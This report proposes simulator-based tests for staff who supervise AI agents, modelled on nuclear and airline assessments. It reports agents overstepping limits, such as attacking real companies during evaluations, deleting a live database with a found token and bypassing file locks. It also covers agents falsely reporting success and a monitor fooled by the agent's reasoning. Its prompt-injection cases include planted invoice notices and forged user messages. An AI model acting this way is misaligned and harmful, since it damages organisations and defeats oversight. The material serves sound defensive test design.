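Every critical task needs four things, including a cue and feedback. The cue can be an alarm, a reading or a step in a procedure, and it doesn't have to reveal that the task is critical. The feedback must show the crew that their action is working or that their inaction is making matters worse.

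A simulator test must also give the crew a way to succeed. If the automatic shutdown, the manual switches and every backup have failed, a crew's failure to shut down the reactor is no evidence about its competence. The NRC's *NUREG-1021 Revision 12 Training on Changes* (2021) states explicitly that this requirement applies to all critical tasks.

Finally, the task needs a measurable limit. The NRC's example is an instruction to start a pump if pressure falls below 1,400 pounds per square inch. This specifies when the crew should act but not when they have failed, so somebody who waited until the pressure reached zero would still have complied. The NRC suggests asking how a person could fail the task and setting the limit accordingly. The best limits are points at which the plant loses a safety function or the crew would have to change strategy. If the scenario can't reach such a point, the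 chief examiner and the plant can agree on a particular reading or a reasonable length of time, as long as the choice isn't arbitrary. The limit must also be observable, which rules out wording such as "understands the significance of the alarm".

These rules exclude some important work. During an accident, for example, a senior operator has to classify how serious the emergency is. This task has a cue, a right answer and a measurable standard, but it can't be a critical task because nothing in the simulator shows whether the classification was correct.

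Examiners can also add a critical task after the scenario if an applicant took an unnecessary action that endangered the plant, even if the applicant later repaired the damage. This makes the grading less predictable for applicants, but scenario authors can't list every dangerous thing a person might do. In an office test, a clerk might respond to a blocked payment by giving the agent wider permissions, and a score sheet that covered only the planned payment would miss this.

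### One scenario from start to finish

The NRC's *Scenario Outline* (2023) for the Point Beach nuclear plant, for example, starts with the reactor at full power and the crew taking over in the middle of a monthly test of an emergency diesel generator. Their first job is simply to shut the generator down and return it to standby.

A fan in the containment building then starts to vibrate, so the crew stops it and starts another. Next, a relief valve sticks open on the pressurizer, the vessel that keeps the reactor's cooling water under pressure. The crew has about two minutes before conditions require a reactor shutdown. After the crew isolates the valve, fish clog the screens on the plant's water intake, and the crew has to turn off a pump and quickly reduce power.

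While the operators are doing this, a small leak of about 30 gallons a minute develops in the cooling system. They can keep up with it by adjusting the flow of replacement water by hand. Then the leak suddenly grows too large for the replacement water to keep up, and the reactor fails to shut down automatically. The first manual shutdown switch also fails, but the second works.

Two of these actions are critical tasks.

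| | Isolate the relief valve | Shut down the reactor by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Cue | Alarms, a red "open" light, heat in the discharge pipe, falling pressure | Power still above 5%, and no lights to show that the control rods are fully in |
| Feedback | A green "closed" light on the block valve; pressure recovers | The rod lights come on and power falls |
| Way to succeed | Close a second valve, which blocks the line | Insert the rods with a manual control |
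| Limit | Before the cooling water comes within 30°F of boiling | Before a step in the emergency procedure at which the crew would turn to adding boron |

The fish make the power reduction necessary, so the crew is already busy with a believable job when the leak starts. The crew can respond to the relief valve event by following either the alarm instructions or the procedure for a coolant leak. The examiner's form lists the steps for both, so nobody loses marks for choosing one over the other.

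The form lists the expected actions for each crew member, with a blank column for the time. Each event also has an end point, at which the examiners have seen enough to move on.

Test writers also have to prepare answers to questions asked during the test. The NRC's *Scenario Outline* (2023) for Byron, another plant, includes replies for the simulator staff, who play colleagues elsewhere on the site. If the crew sends somebody to inspect a failed pump, the simulator staff wait two minutes and then report what that person would have found. Similarly, if a clerk phones the supplier to check an account number, the person playing the supplier would need a scripted answer. Otherwise the clerk's result could depend on how helpful that person was.

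### Trial runs and secrecy

Somebody has to run each scenario on the simulator before the exam to make sure it works. Typically the plant's staff do this while writing it, and the examiners repeat it on a visit to the site. They also prepare a spare scenario in case one goes wrong on the day. Checking matters because a slip in the documents could confuse an applicant who was doing everything right. In the Byron documents, for example, one of two cooling pumps trips in the outline, but the other trips in the notes for the simulator staff.

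The NRC takes similar care to stop applicants from learning what is in the exam. Anyone who knows its detailed contents signs a security agreement and then can't coach the applicants or train them individually. The simulator's saved starting conditions, recordings and remote screens may also show what the exam writers have been rehearsing. One plant asked whether the room where they keep the exam needs a solid ceiling. The NRC replied that this was a matter of common sense, but that the writers should probably lock the papers in a cabinet if someone could crawl over the wall unnoticed.

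The NRC also limits how much exam material can be reused. Every scenario must include at least two events, not counting routine changes in reactivity, that weren't in the plant's last two licensing exams. Exam writers can repeat the reactivity changes because there are a limited number of ways to make them. Several crews can take the same scenario on the same day if the plant keeps them apart, but nobody can use it again the next day. When plants asked whether a signed confidentiality agreement would be enough to allow next-day reuse, the NRC said no. The rule is less strict for short tasks. Up to three of a reactor operator's 11 systems tasks can come from the last two exams if the exam writer picks them at random.

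Office staff talk to each other too. If one clerk mentions over lunch that the fault is in the bank details, everyone tested that afternoon will know to look there.

### How airlines turn a task list into a simulated flight

US airlines can train and test crews under the traditional rules or join the Advanced Qualification Program (AQP), a voluntary alternative that the FAA introduced in *Advanced Qualification Program* (1990). The FAA's 2017 guidance, also titled *Advanced Qualification Program*, explains that AQP replaces a set number of training hours with training and evaluation to a standard of proficiency. Airlines can propose what to test, and how, when and where to test it. Under the FAA's *Advanced Qualification Program* (2005), the rule that continued the program, they must justify any departure from traditional practice with a documented analysis of what their operations require.

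Johnson and Goldsmith, in *A Guide to the Evaluation Aspects of Entering AQP*, describe how airlines do this. The airline lists the tasks a crew must be able to do in each phase of flight, and the knowledge and skills those tasks require. It then writes qualification standards, which define what counts as doing each task proficiently. A database links every part of the training course to a task and a standard, so the airline can check that it teaches and tests everything on the list. Another database stores crews' results without their names. If many crews handle the same problem badly, the airline can trace the weakness to a particular part of the course.

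Airlines test how crews combine these skills mainly through the line operational evaluation, a simulated flight that an instructor grades. *A Framework for Understanding Crew Performance Assessment Issues* (Baker and Dismukes, 2002) describes how airlines divide the flight into event sets. Each event set covers one or more phases of the flight and usually begins with a trigger, such as a nose wheel that fails to retract after take-off.

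In one sample event set, the trigger is a warning message about an engine's oil filter. The instructor looks for technical actions: following the engine procedure, contacting the company, and diverting to another airport. The grade sheet also lists four aspects of teamwork: how the crew divide the work, communicate, gather information, and choose and carry out a plan. Pilots call these skills crew resource management.

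Airlines try to describe such skills as observable behaviours. In one of Johnson and Goldsmith's examples, once the crew has identified the problem, the captain says aloud who will fly and who will monitor. An instructor can hear whether this happens, whereas "shows good leadership" is open to interpretation. Some items on the sample sheet are less precise, such as "open communication and crew member respect", which leaves much to the instructor's judgement.

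Even a precise list of behaviours will be incomplete. Johnson and Goldsmith point out that a pilot may do well on every listed behaviour and then make a serious error that isn't on the list. They therefore recommend that instructors grade the event set as a whole separately from the individual behaviours. The NRC deals with much the same problem by adding critical tasks after a scenario.

### Why a full flight, and why a graded one

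Before the 1980s, airline testing concentrated on separate manoeuvres. Baker and Dismukes give the example of a steep turn in which the pilot must stay within 100 feet of the right altitude and 5 knots of the right speed. This kind of check is precise and easy to repeat, but the pilot knows which skill the examiner is testing. The check can't show whether a crew would notice a developing fault, divide the work and decide to divert while also flying the aircraft.

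Line-oriented flight training, introduced in the 1980s, let crews practise on realistic simulated flights without being graded. Crews can make mistakes and discuss them freely, but the training doesn't give the airline a basis for deciding whether a particular pilot is ready to fly. The line operational evaluation also uses a realistic simulated flight, but it is graded.

Airlines in AQP still assess individual manoeuvres separately, which mainly tests technical skill, and use the simulated flight to see how crews combine their skills. The NRC similarly separates job performance measures from scenarios. An employer could likewise use a short exercise to check that a clerk can find a supplier's current bank details, and then see whether the clerk thinks to look them up during a month-end payment run.

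Halldale's trade article *Clearing the Confusion About AQP, CBTA, & EBT* quotes the criticism that AQP is "task and procedure oriented" and may neglect non-technical skills, such as teamwork and judgement. It replies that AQP was the first aviation training system to build crew resource management into every part of pilot training. *14 CFR Ch. I* in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) supports that reply, since it requires AQP courses to train and evaluate technical skills and crew resource management together. The criticism is still a useful warning for anyone who starts from a list of tasks, because a clerk's list will include paying the invoice but may omit questioning where the account number came from.

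It is also hard to run the simulator and grade the crew at the same time. Baker and Dismukes report that the airline instructor typically does both, often while playing air traffic control, so the sample grade sheet has a "missed" box for behaviour that the instructor was too busy to see. In NRC exams, the plant's staff run the simulator, and each applicant is normally assigned one examiner.

### The common steps, applied to an office

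Both industries list the tasks in a job, decide which ones matter for safety, and define what counts as doing each one properly. They then build a realistic sequence of events, give each event a trigger, and write down what the observer should look for. Using this method for office AI tools is only a proposal.

The NRC's criteria for a critical task don't fully fit the clerk's payment. If the agent has used a stale source, the cue is the account number in the permission prompt, and the clerk succeeds by checking the supplier database and denying the payment before the bank sends the money. But a clerk who approves the wrong account gets no feedback about the mistake and sees only "payment complete", whereas a reactor crew that leaves a valve open can watch the pressure fall. Without feedback, the payment wouldn't count as a critical task under the NRC's rules, and classifying an emergency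 doesn't count for the same reason. An employer would have to drop the feedback requirement, because mistakes with no visible sign are among the most important ones to test.

Office agents also change faster than reactors. Plants normally send their scenario outlines to the NRC about 150 days before an exam, and can expect the reactor to work in much the same way on exam day. In those five months, an office agent may get a new model, layout and default settings, as happened when Anthropic turned on auto mode for many of its users. Scenarios built around the job, such as paying the right supplier the right amount, should last longer than ones built around a particular screen, but someone would still have to rerun them after each major update.

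Reactor crews also have written procedures for most of what they do, so examiners can point to the step an applicant missed. Many offices have no written rule for checking an agent's work. The employer has to write one and teach it before the test, or staff will fail for not knowing what the assessor expected.

Because reactor operators must be licensed, their test has an independence that an office test would lack. Even when a plant writes the exam, the NRC approves it and NRC examiners run the operating test. An employer that tests its own clerks writes and marks the test itself, and it has an obvious incentive to make the test easy because it needs payments to go out on time.

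Paying for one examiner per applicant is feasible for a small group of future reactor operators, but not for thousands of office workers. Simulator time is also expensive, which is one reason to fit eight events into a single session, as at Point Beach. But a clerk might process hundreds of correct payments before meeting a bad one. A scenario with a fault every ten minutes would show whether the clerk can deal with faults, but much less about whether they still check carefully after a long quiet spell. Testing that could take an afternoon of ordinary invoices for each planted fault.

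## Building a test environment for AI tools

A simulator for the accounts clerk has to let an agent appear to pay invoices, change records and email suppliers while no money moves and no message leaves the company. The design proposed here reuses components that researchers built mostly to test agents rather than the people who supervise them.

### The parts of the simulator

The clerk works in a copy of the tool's interface, with the same permission prompts, buttons and way of opening the agent's sources. For their programming experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues built an interface that put the task brief, the code, the agent's replies and a space for trying things out on one screen. Participants did two practice tasks first, so that unfamiliarity with the interface wouldn't lower their scores. The researchers also revised the interface and tasks after trials with six people, whose results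 they excluded. These trials didn't reveal how much harder some of the planted defects were than others, so an employer should expect a few trial runs to miss problems too.

The interface connects to invented records and mock services, which accept changes as the real services would but have no effect outside the test. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, by Baek, Noh and colleagues, describes such a set-up. The AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea tested three AI models on 12 workplace and personal tasks. They ran most services on their own machines, including a file store, a database and a code repository, and could set the dates on records to suit each scenario. They also included files unrelated to the task. The clerk's simulator needs unrelated files too, because if the shared folder holds only an invoice and an old spreadsheet, the spreadsheet is obviously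 important.

The mock services must also agree with each other. When the clerk approves a payment, it should show up in the mock bank, reduce the balance and change the ledger. If the clerk then cancels it, all three should change back. Otherwise, the most careful clerks will waste time on discrepancies that the test writer never intended.

The test writer plants faults by altering a record, a service's reply, the agent's next action or the wording of a prompt. A log has to record both what the agent did and what it claimed to have done. In one of Baek and colleagues' runs, an agent wrote to a new employee that the staff handbook was attached, but the log of its tool calls showed it had attached nothing.

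The log should also show which records the clerk opened, when, and what the clerk decided. More elaborate monitoring may not be worth the trouble. Dissanayake and colleagues recorded participants' gaze with smart glasses and their heart and breathing rates with a watch, but neither reliably showed who had dealt with a silent defect. Pauses were more informative, as participants who fixed the defect spent about 62% of the task not typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it. An assessor who measured effort by clicks and keystrokes could therefore mark down people who were reading.

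Finally, a reset returns every record, mailbox, balance and date to its starting state and clears the agent's memory. If the reset misses something, the next clerk may be confused by, for example, a payment that the previous clerk cancelled.

### Recorded, scripted and live agents

The hardest design choice is how to produce the agent's behaviour, because it determines what the assessor can score fairly.

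| Agent | What candidates get | What an assessor can score fairly |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded run | The same actions at the same moments | Whether they stop it, when, and why |
| Scripted agent | The same faults, with prepared responses to likely choices | Approvals, refusals, checks and any follow-up the script covers |
| Live model | Different behaviour in each session | The limits they set; their handling of a fault, if one occurs |

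A recording, like the one Tang and colleagues used to study manipulative websites, is cheap to make and shows every clerk the agent proposing the same £4,180 payment to the same wrong account. But if a clerk tells the agent to use the supplier database, the recording still shows it using the old spreadsheet, so the test has to end when the clerk first steps in. A recording is also unfair to a clerk who would have named the right record at the start, because at work that instruction might have prevented the fault.

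A scripted agent can respond to the clerk's choices. If the clerk asks where the account number came from, the agent names the spreadsheet, and if the clerk denies the payment, it offers to look elsewhere. The writing work grows quickly, because three possible responses at each of five points give 243 routes through the scenario unless the writer merges the branches. To merge them, the writer can have the agent go on to draft the supplier's email whatever the clerk decided about the payment.

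Responses to typed instructions are harder to script because a clerk can write anything and will soon recognize stock replies. A language model could write the agent's side of the conversation while the script controls every tool call, but it would need tight limits. Baek and colleagues used a model to play the human user, and it sometimes made things up. Once, when an agent couldn't find a flight booking, the simulated user invented a confirmation number, flight times and a price. Giving the model more facts about the scenario generally reduced the problem. In a test of staff, one invented answer about the source of an account number could make a correct decision look wrong.

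A live model can respond to any instruction, but it gives candidates different tests. Baek and colleagues ran each scenario ten times with each model, in two environments that institutes in Singapore and Korea had built separately. One model completed Singapore's six scenarios without any errors in 35 of 60 runs in Singapore's environment, but 21 of 60 in Korea's. The other two models' results differed much less between environments. Whether or not the environment affects the results, one clerk may get an agent that makes a serious mistake while the next clerk gets one that works perfectly.

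The planted attack may also fail against a live model. At the 0.09% success rate that Trajectory Labs found for Anthropic's latest models with permission checks off, an assessor would need about 1,100 attempts on average to produce one hijacked agent. A weaker model would be easier to hijack, but the clerk wouldn't be supervising the tool they use at work.

When the agent resists, the clerk has nothing to catch, so the assessor shouldn't record a pass. Baek and colleagues had the same problem when scoring agents. If an agent never reached the step at which it might leak data, they marked that safety question "not applicable", left it out of the score and reported how often this happened. In one set of runs, it happened with 19% of the safety questions for one model. An employer could follow the same rule and use live models mainly for practice and for checking how well staff write instructions,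 which the assessor can read whatever the agent does.

Changing only the text of a permission prompt, as in Anthropic's experiment, is simpler than making a model misbehave, and it lets the test writer plant the same fault at any point in a session.

This works well for a fault that is visible in the prompt, such as an unrequested deletion, but badly for the clerk's wrong account number. If the writer has changed only the prompt, a clerk who opens the draft payment will find the correct account there and may reasonably approve it. The test would then penalise the clerk for investigating. To test whether people check, the writer has to plant the fault in the records and the agent's actions as well, so that everything the clerk might look at is consistent with the scenario.

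### How much realism a test needs

Simulator designers distinguish three kinds of realism, or fidelity. Physical fidelity is how closely the simulator looks and feels like the real thing, so that a clerk sees the usual prompt in the usual place. Functional fidelity is how closely it behaves like the real thing, so that a payment the clerk denies is not made. Psychological fidelity is how closely it matches the real demands on a person's attention and judgement, including the temptation to click "approve" and move on.

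A plain imitation of the screen may have a good deal of psychological fidelity if the clerk is also answering a supplier's questions and trying to finish by five, while even a perfect copy has little if the clerk has nothing to do except look for the fault.

More realism doesn't necessarily improve training. *The minimal relationship between simulation fidelity and transfer of learning* (Norman, Dore and Grierson, 2012) reviewed 24 comparisons of elaborate and simple simulators in medical training. Both kinds improved performance, but nearly all the studies found no significant advantage for the elaborate ones, and the average differences were only 1% to 2%. Those studies measured learning, so they don't show how realistic an assessment should be. It seems sensible to concentrate on making the details that affect the score realistic. For the clerk, the wording of the prompt and the date on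 the spreadsheet matter more than the colour of the menu.

The US rules for reactor simulators are similar. Under section 55.46 of the NRC's *Part 55—Operators' Licenses*, a simulator modelled on a particular plant must be "sufficient in scope and fidelity" for the tasks in the operating test and in later retraining. It must respond to the operator's actions as the plant would, in normal conditions and in accidents. By definition, such a simulator also models the control-room consoles and lets operators use the plant's own procedures. A plant needs the NRC's approval to test people on any other kind of simulator or on the reactor itself.

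The NRC's *Nuclear Power Plant Simulation Facilities for Use in Operator Training*, a 2022 staff working draft that is not an official position, argues that simulators that closely match the plant minimise the differences between the test and the job, so examiners can make pass-fail judgements "with confidence". This is plausible, but the draft gives no measurements of how much accuracy a less faithful simulator would lose.

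Section 55.46 also requires plants to keep testing the simulator for as long as they use it, and to correct any differences they find. They must keep each set of results for four years or until newer results replace it. Before an operating test, they must make any uncorrected failures available to the NRC. The NRC's *Draft Regulatory Guide* (2026) would endorse a 2018 industry standard for meeting these requirements. The details may change because, as of March 2026, the NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* listed a planned proposal affecting Part 55.

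An employer could adopt the same routine cheaply. Someone would carry out a standard set of actions, such as approving, denying and cancelling a payment, in both the real tool and the copy. They would then compare the results and give the assessor a list of any differences before the next test.

### What can spoil a test

Invented data is often easy to spot. For example, the supplier is called Test Supplies Ltd, every invoice is for a round sum, and all the files date from the same minute. Most damagingly, only one supplier has two sets of bank details, so the oddity gives away the answer. Giving several suppliers old details, duplicate entries and odd but legitimate invoices fixes this. Copying real records would be easier, but it would expose personal data and give the agent access to real customers' addresses.

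A simulation also tends to leave out colleagues and deadlines. One participant in Dissanayake and colleagues' study said, "These tasks felt low stakes", and admitted to trying less hard as a result. A test can bring back some of the pressure with a payment deadline, a second task and a caller who wants an answer. It can also provide a manager for the clerk to consult, since asking someone is often the right response to a doubtful payment. A clerk who has nobody to ask must guess, so the assessor learns little about what that clerk would do at work.

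Live agents can also notice that they are in a simulation. Baek and colleagues saw this rarely, and only in the flight-booking task. After a card payment failed, one agent decided the website was a demonstration and looked for a test payment button. Another couldn't open the booking site, so it invented a reservation and started adding the flights to the calendar. An assessor might conclude from such a run that the clerk had failed to control a dishonest agent. But the broken website prompted the behaviour, which might never occur at work.

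A software update can also make the simulator obsolete. If the real tool no longer asks for approval of each action, as in Claude Code's auto mode, a simulator full of permission prompts tests staff on approvals they no longer make. Administrators can keep Claude Code's default mode fixed across the organisation, which gives test writers time to update the simulator. Test writers should also record the exact version they copied. Trajectory Labs recorded the versions it used when it compared Claude Code with OpenAI's Codex. This was useful because OpenAI released a new version of Codex's automatic reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results.

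### Keeping the test away from real systems

In 2026, Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests that were supposed to have no internet connection. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the first three cases. An outside company, Irregular, had built the test environments. In each test, a model had to break into a fictional company's computers and find hidden information. The model's instructions described the test as a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

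One fictional company shared its name with a real website. When Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the fictional target, it attacked the real company instead, in four runs, and gained access to a database holding several hundred rows of real data. In another test, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public registry from which programmers install Python software. The package stayed there for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. In a third case, an unreleased model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after identifying the company as real.

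The two victims that Anthropic could reach at first had noticed nothing. Anthropic found out only in July, when OpenAI's disclosure about its own models prompted a search of 141,006 old test runs. That search missed a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic disclosed in September.

In July, Anthropic regarded the incidents as closer to an operational failure, because the models had been misinformed about where they were. By September, it had concluded that the models had also acted recklessly and explained away evidence that the systems were real. It still believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents.

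These models were told to attack something and ran without the usual safeguards against misuse. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. But an office agent with an open connection could do harm in its normal work, such as paying suppliers and emailing people. Baek and colleagues deliberately left a few real connections in place. They couldn't easily reproduce the messaging service Slack, so agents posted to a real workspace. In one run, an agent that had wrongly reported a successful flight booking put two events into a real Google calendar. A payment may be harder to undo than a false calendar entry, which is easy to delete.

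Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the precautions it now asks outside organisations to take when they test its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards. By default, the test environment has no internet access and connects only to the model. The keys for that connection stay outside the environment, and testers verify the isolation before every evaluation. In the clerk's simulator, testers could check that attempts to email an outside address and contact the real bank both fail. The agent should have only passwords that work in the mock services, so that one wrong network setting isn't enough to let it move real money. The employer should also check that nobody else uses the invented suppliers' names and web addresses.

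Anthropic also asks testers to confirm that each task is possible, because agents that can't finish a task often look for another way to do it. A mock bank that crashes halfway through a session could also lead an agent to look for another way.

Limits on the agent should be instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than claims, such as "You do not have internet access". If somebody leaves a connection open, an instruction still applies, but a claim becomes false and gives the agent a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise.

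The last precaution is a monitor that ends the run and alerts a person if the agent goes outside its limits. It should watch tool calls and network traffic as well as the agent's reasoning, because the reasoning can be misleading. When Anthropic tried its newer monitors on the incidents, the live ones reliably caught the behaviour, but one type that reviews the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the PyPI attack, because that reasoning included a persuasive argument that everything was simulated.

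A recorded or fully scripted agent avoids most of these risks because no model is deciding what to do next. The clerk could still cause damage by mistaking the real tool for the copy, and a more realistic copy makes that mistake easier. Running the test on a separate computer with a separate login makes it less likely that someone will approve a real payment thinking it is part of the test.

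## Test scenarios for prompt injection and unauthorised actions

A prompt injection and an agent that oversteps its task look much the same to the operator, because in both cases the agent proposes or has already taken an action that nobody asked for. A clerk who asked for a reconciliation and is asked to approve a change to a supplier's bank details can refuse without knowing the cause, but what the clerk should do next depends on it. Text that an attacker planted in an invoice is still there after the refusal, and the agent may act on it again. An agent that was trying to get round a locked folder may look for another way in. If the clerk's own request was vague, the main remedy is a clearer request.

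Test scenarios should look alike when the clerk has to decide, but differ in what caused the action and in what the clerk must do afterwards.

### Agents that went beyond their task

When someone at Anthropic asked Claude Code to set up read-only access to billing, the agent tried to use a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. In another session, an upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Neither case involved an attacker, and in both the agent was trying to complete its task. The auto mode classifier blocked both actions. Anthropic chose these cases to show its classifier working, so they don't show how often such actions get through.

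In April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, ran into a login problem during routine work, according to reports collected by the AI Incident Database (2026). The agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the company's live database and the backups stored with it. heise online's *AI agent deletes data* adds that PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know it could delete data. The deletion took nine seconds, and the last available backup was three months old. Nobody could have stepped in once the deletion began, so only controls already in place could have helped.

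An agent can take an unauthorised action because the request was ambiguous. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked the agent to "clean up old branches", perhaps meaning only the copies on their own computer. The agent began deleting branches on the shared server. Another user asked it to "cancel my job", and it picked the job with the most similar name, which could have been someone else's. In most of the missed dangerous actions that Anthropic examined, the classifier that checks the agent's actions had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission.

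Agents often take risky actions when they meet ordinary errors. In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) gave agents simple tasks and simulated everyday errors, such as missing files, refused permissions and unavailable web pages. In 64.9% of 2,000 runs, the agent responded with at least one action that the researchers' grading system rated medium or high risk, such as searching unrelated files, emailing strangers or giving itself more privileges. In 406 successful runs without errors, the same system found only one such action. Several of the agents had unrestricted access to the test machine, so agents with tighter permissions would probably succeed at fewer of these actions.

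In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) had three models continue real coding sessions while another model played the user and simulated the computer's responses. When a file they needed was locked, the models got round the lock in 87% to 94% of sessions, and in one session the model tried six ways to do so. A written rule against editing locked files stopped two of the models completely, but the third, Kimi K3, still got round the lock in 13 of 100 sessions. Kimi K3 also changed files in 31 of 100 sessions in which the user had only asked questions. An agent could likewise unblock a supplier when a clerk has only asked why it is blocked.

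Newer models don't necessarily overstep less. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 is more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 also wiped a few users' home folders by mistake while trying to set up a temporary one.

People often have to object before a coding agent corrects itself. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 coding sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected or complained about the agent. The agent had broken an explicit instruction in 38.3% of the episodes and gone beyond the request in 10.2%. Only 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse, but in most of those the agent had crossed an explicit limit on its authority, for example by finalising a software release without confirmation. Of the fixes shown in the records, 91.5% followed an objection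 from the developer. That share is partly a result of the method, which found episodes by looking for objections and so can't count overreach that nobody noticed.

### Why wording alone cannot identify an injection

Some planted text is easy to spot, for instance because it tells the agent to ignore its earlier instructions. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, argue that such signs are a poor basis for defence, because the same message can be proper or improper depending on what the user delegated. They take five questions about information flows from contextual integrity, a theory of privacy, and apply them to an agent's actions. The questions are who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is, and on what authority it moves. For the clerk, the most important question is who authorised the action.

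One test used 4,200 pairs of work emails, with the emails in each pair identical except for one clause. One email contained a claim that the assistant already had authority to act, for example under a company policy, and the other had an ordinary request or remark in its place. An AI assistant received each email twice, once with a user instruction that allowed only reading and once with an instruction that allowed a reply.

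| What the user asked for | Proper response to either email | Replies by Llama 3.3: ordinary clause, authority clause |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise the emails | Send nothing | 49.8%, 54.0% |
| Reply to confirm receipt | Send a reply | 97.3%, 97.7% |

The claim of authority made little difference to Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta. More seriously, the model replied about half the time when the user had asked only for a summary. A version trained to resist prompt injection did worse, replying at least 85% of the time.

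Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also tested two injection-detection programs on the emails. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, the programs scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the two versions apart. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because someone could probably train a program to recognise claims of authority. But recognising the claim wouldn't settle whether a reply was proper, which also depends on what the user asked for, and a program given only the email doesn't have that information.

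Their more general argument concerns two situations that look identical to the agent after it has checked everything it can. In the first, the supplier really has changed banks and the user wants the record updated. In the second, an attacker has made it look that way. Since the agent can't tell them apart, it must update the record with the same probability, *p*, in both. It then carries out the attack with probability *p* and wrongly refuses the genuine request with probability 1 − *p*, so reducing one error rate raises the other by the same amount.

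The argument doesn't prove that such a pair always exists, despite the "always" in the paper's title. It depends on what the agent can check, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept that better verification or a question to the user can help the agent tell the two cases apart. A clerk can often do this easily, because they remember what they asked for and can phone the supplier.

This advantage matters because forged permission works well on agents. In another experiment, an attacking model repeatedly rewrote its emails to make an assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 send a reply that the user hadn't authorised. The rewritten emails succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the originals. The most common trick was to include a fake earlier message from the user. The agent couldn't check who had written that message, but a clerk might recognise that they hadn't written it.

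An agent can also treat permission for one request as permission for another. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian sent agents emails in which a colleague made two requests, one that the user had authorised and an unauthorised one to write to an outsider. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote to the outsider in 6% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and GPT-5.2 in 65%. When the user stated that outside messages needed approval, the rate fell to zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and to 12% for GPT-5.2. A clerk can make the same mistake by treating a change of bank details as part of the reconciliation because both concern the same invoice.

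### A matched set of scenarios

A fair test therefore has to keep the message the same and vary what the clerk asked for. The proposed scenarios below apply this idea to an accounts office, but nobody has yet tried them on staff.

In every version, the clerk starts at two o'clock, asks the agent to reconcile 40 invoices with their purchase orders and prepare a payment file, and releases the file to the bank at four. Company rules let a clerk change a supplier's bank details only with a verified form, which records that a colleague phoned the supplier on a number the company already had. The agent can correct phone numbers and addresses by itself, but needs approval to change bank details or its own access.

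In scenarios (a) and (b), the printing supplier's invoice includes the same notice of new bank details, worded so that the agent will treat it as an instruction to update the supplier's record. The clerk sees the same permission prompt in both, proposing an account ending 6058. In (a), an attacker wrote the notice, and the clerk asked the agent only for a reconciliation. In (b), the supplier wrote the notice, a colleague has verified it, and the clerk asked the agent to make the change.

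Scenario (c) has no attacker and no notice. The agent can't open a folder of purchase orders, so it asks for the role of finance administrator. The role would let it open the folder, but also change supplier records and release payments.

| | (a) Planted text | (b) Genuine request | (c) Access error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cues | The clerk didn't ask for a change; there is no form; the new number comes only from the invoice | The clerk did ask; the form records the phone call; its account number matches the prompt | The log has an access error just before the request; the prompt lists the role's powers; the job needs only read access to one folder |
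| Required before the payment file is released | Keep the payment from going to the new account | Make the change, or hold the payment while someone checks | Refuse the role, or withdraw it before the agent can misuse it |
| Acceptable responses | Deny the change, or hold the payment and ask a manager | Compare the numbers and approve, or phone the supplier again first | Deny the role, then ask IT for read access, check those orders personally, or leave them unreconciled and list them |

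*GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a close precedent for (a). A note on an invoice led a banking assistant to select the wrong payee. The run ended when the assistant asked the user to confirm the payment, and the researchers counted the attack as unsuccessful because no money had moved. In the clerk's test, the assessment begins with that request for confirmation.

The critical task in (a) is to keep the money out of the new account. The natural deadline is the release of the file, because after that the clerk can't recall the money without help. Suppose a clerk approves the change at 2:30 pm, sees the unfamiliar account in the file preview at 3:45 pm, and removes the payment from the file. That clerk has completed the critical task, but only just. An assessor should record both the earlier approval and the late catch.

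Scenario (b) is a harmless control. It has no critical task in the nuclear industry's sense, because wrongly refusing it would delay a payment but endanger little. Comparing (a) with (b) shows whether the clerk is using the right information. A clerk who refuses both may distrust all bank changes, and one who approves both may not be reading the prompts. Only a clerk who refuses (a) and approves (b) shows signs of having acted on the difference between them, though with one pair this could be luck.

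In (c), the critical task is to keep the agent from holding the wider role. If the clerk approves the role, the time limit is shorter, because the agent can then release the payment file itself. The script could have the agent do this after ten minutes, which gives the clerk a short but fair chance to notice and withdraw the role.

In scenario (c), there are several acceptable ways for the agent to respond when it is refused access. *AC4A* (2026), a proposed system for controlling agents' permissions, lets an agent ask the user for the missing permission, suggest a way to do without it, or work out which permissions it needs and wait for approval. In a fourth mode, which the paper describes as insecure, the agent grants itself permissions until the action works. A clerk who approves the administrator role "just for today" gets much the same result. Scenario (c) also needs a harmless control,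 in which the agent asks only to read the missing folder and company rules allow the clerk to agree.

A vague instruction is harder to build into a test, because the test writer can't control how vague the clerk's instructions will be. One solution is to have the clerk take over from a colleague who asked the agent to "tidy up the supplier list" and then went home. The agent now proposes to delete 14 suppliers with no invoices this year. The clerk should refuse, find out what the colleague meant, and give the agent a narrower instruction. Suspending the agent's access would be excessive, because nothing has attacked the system.

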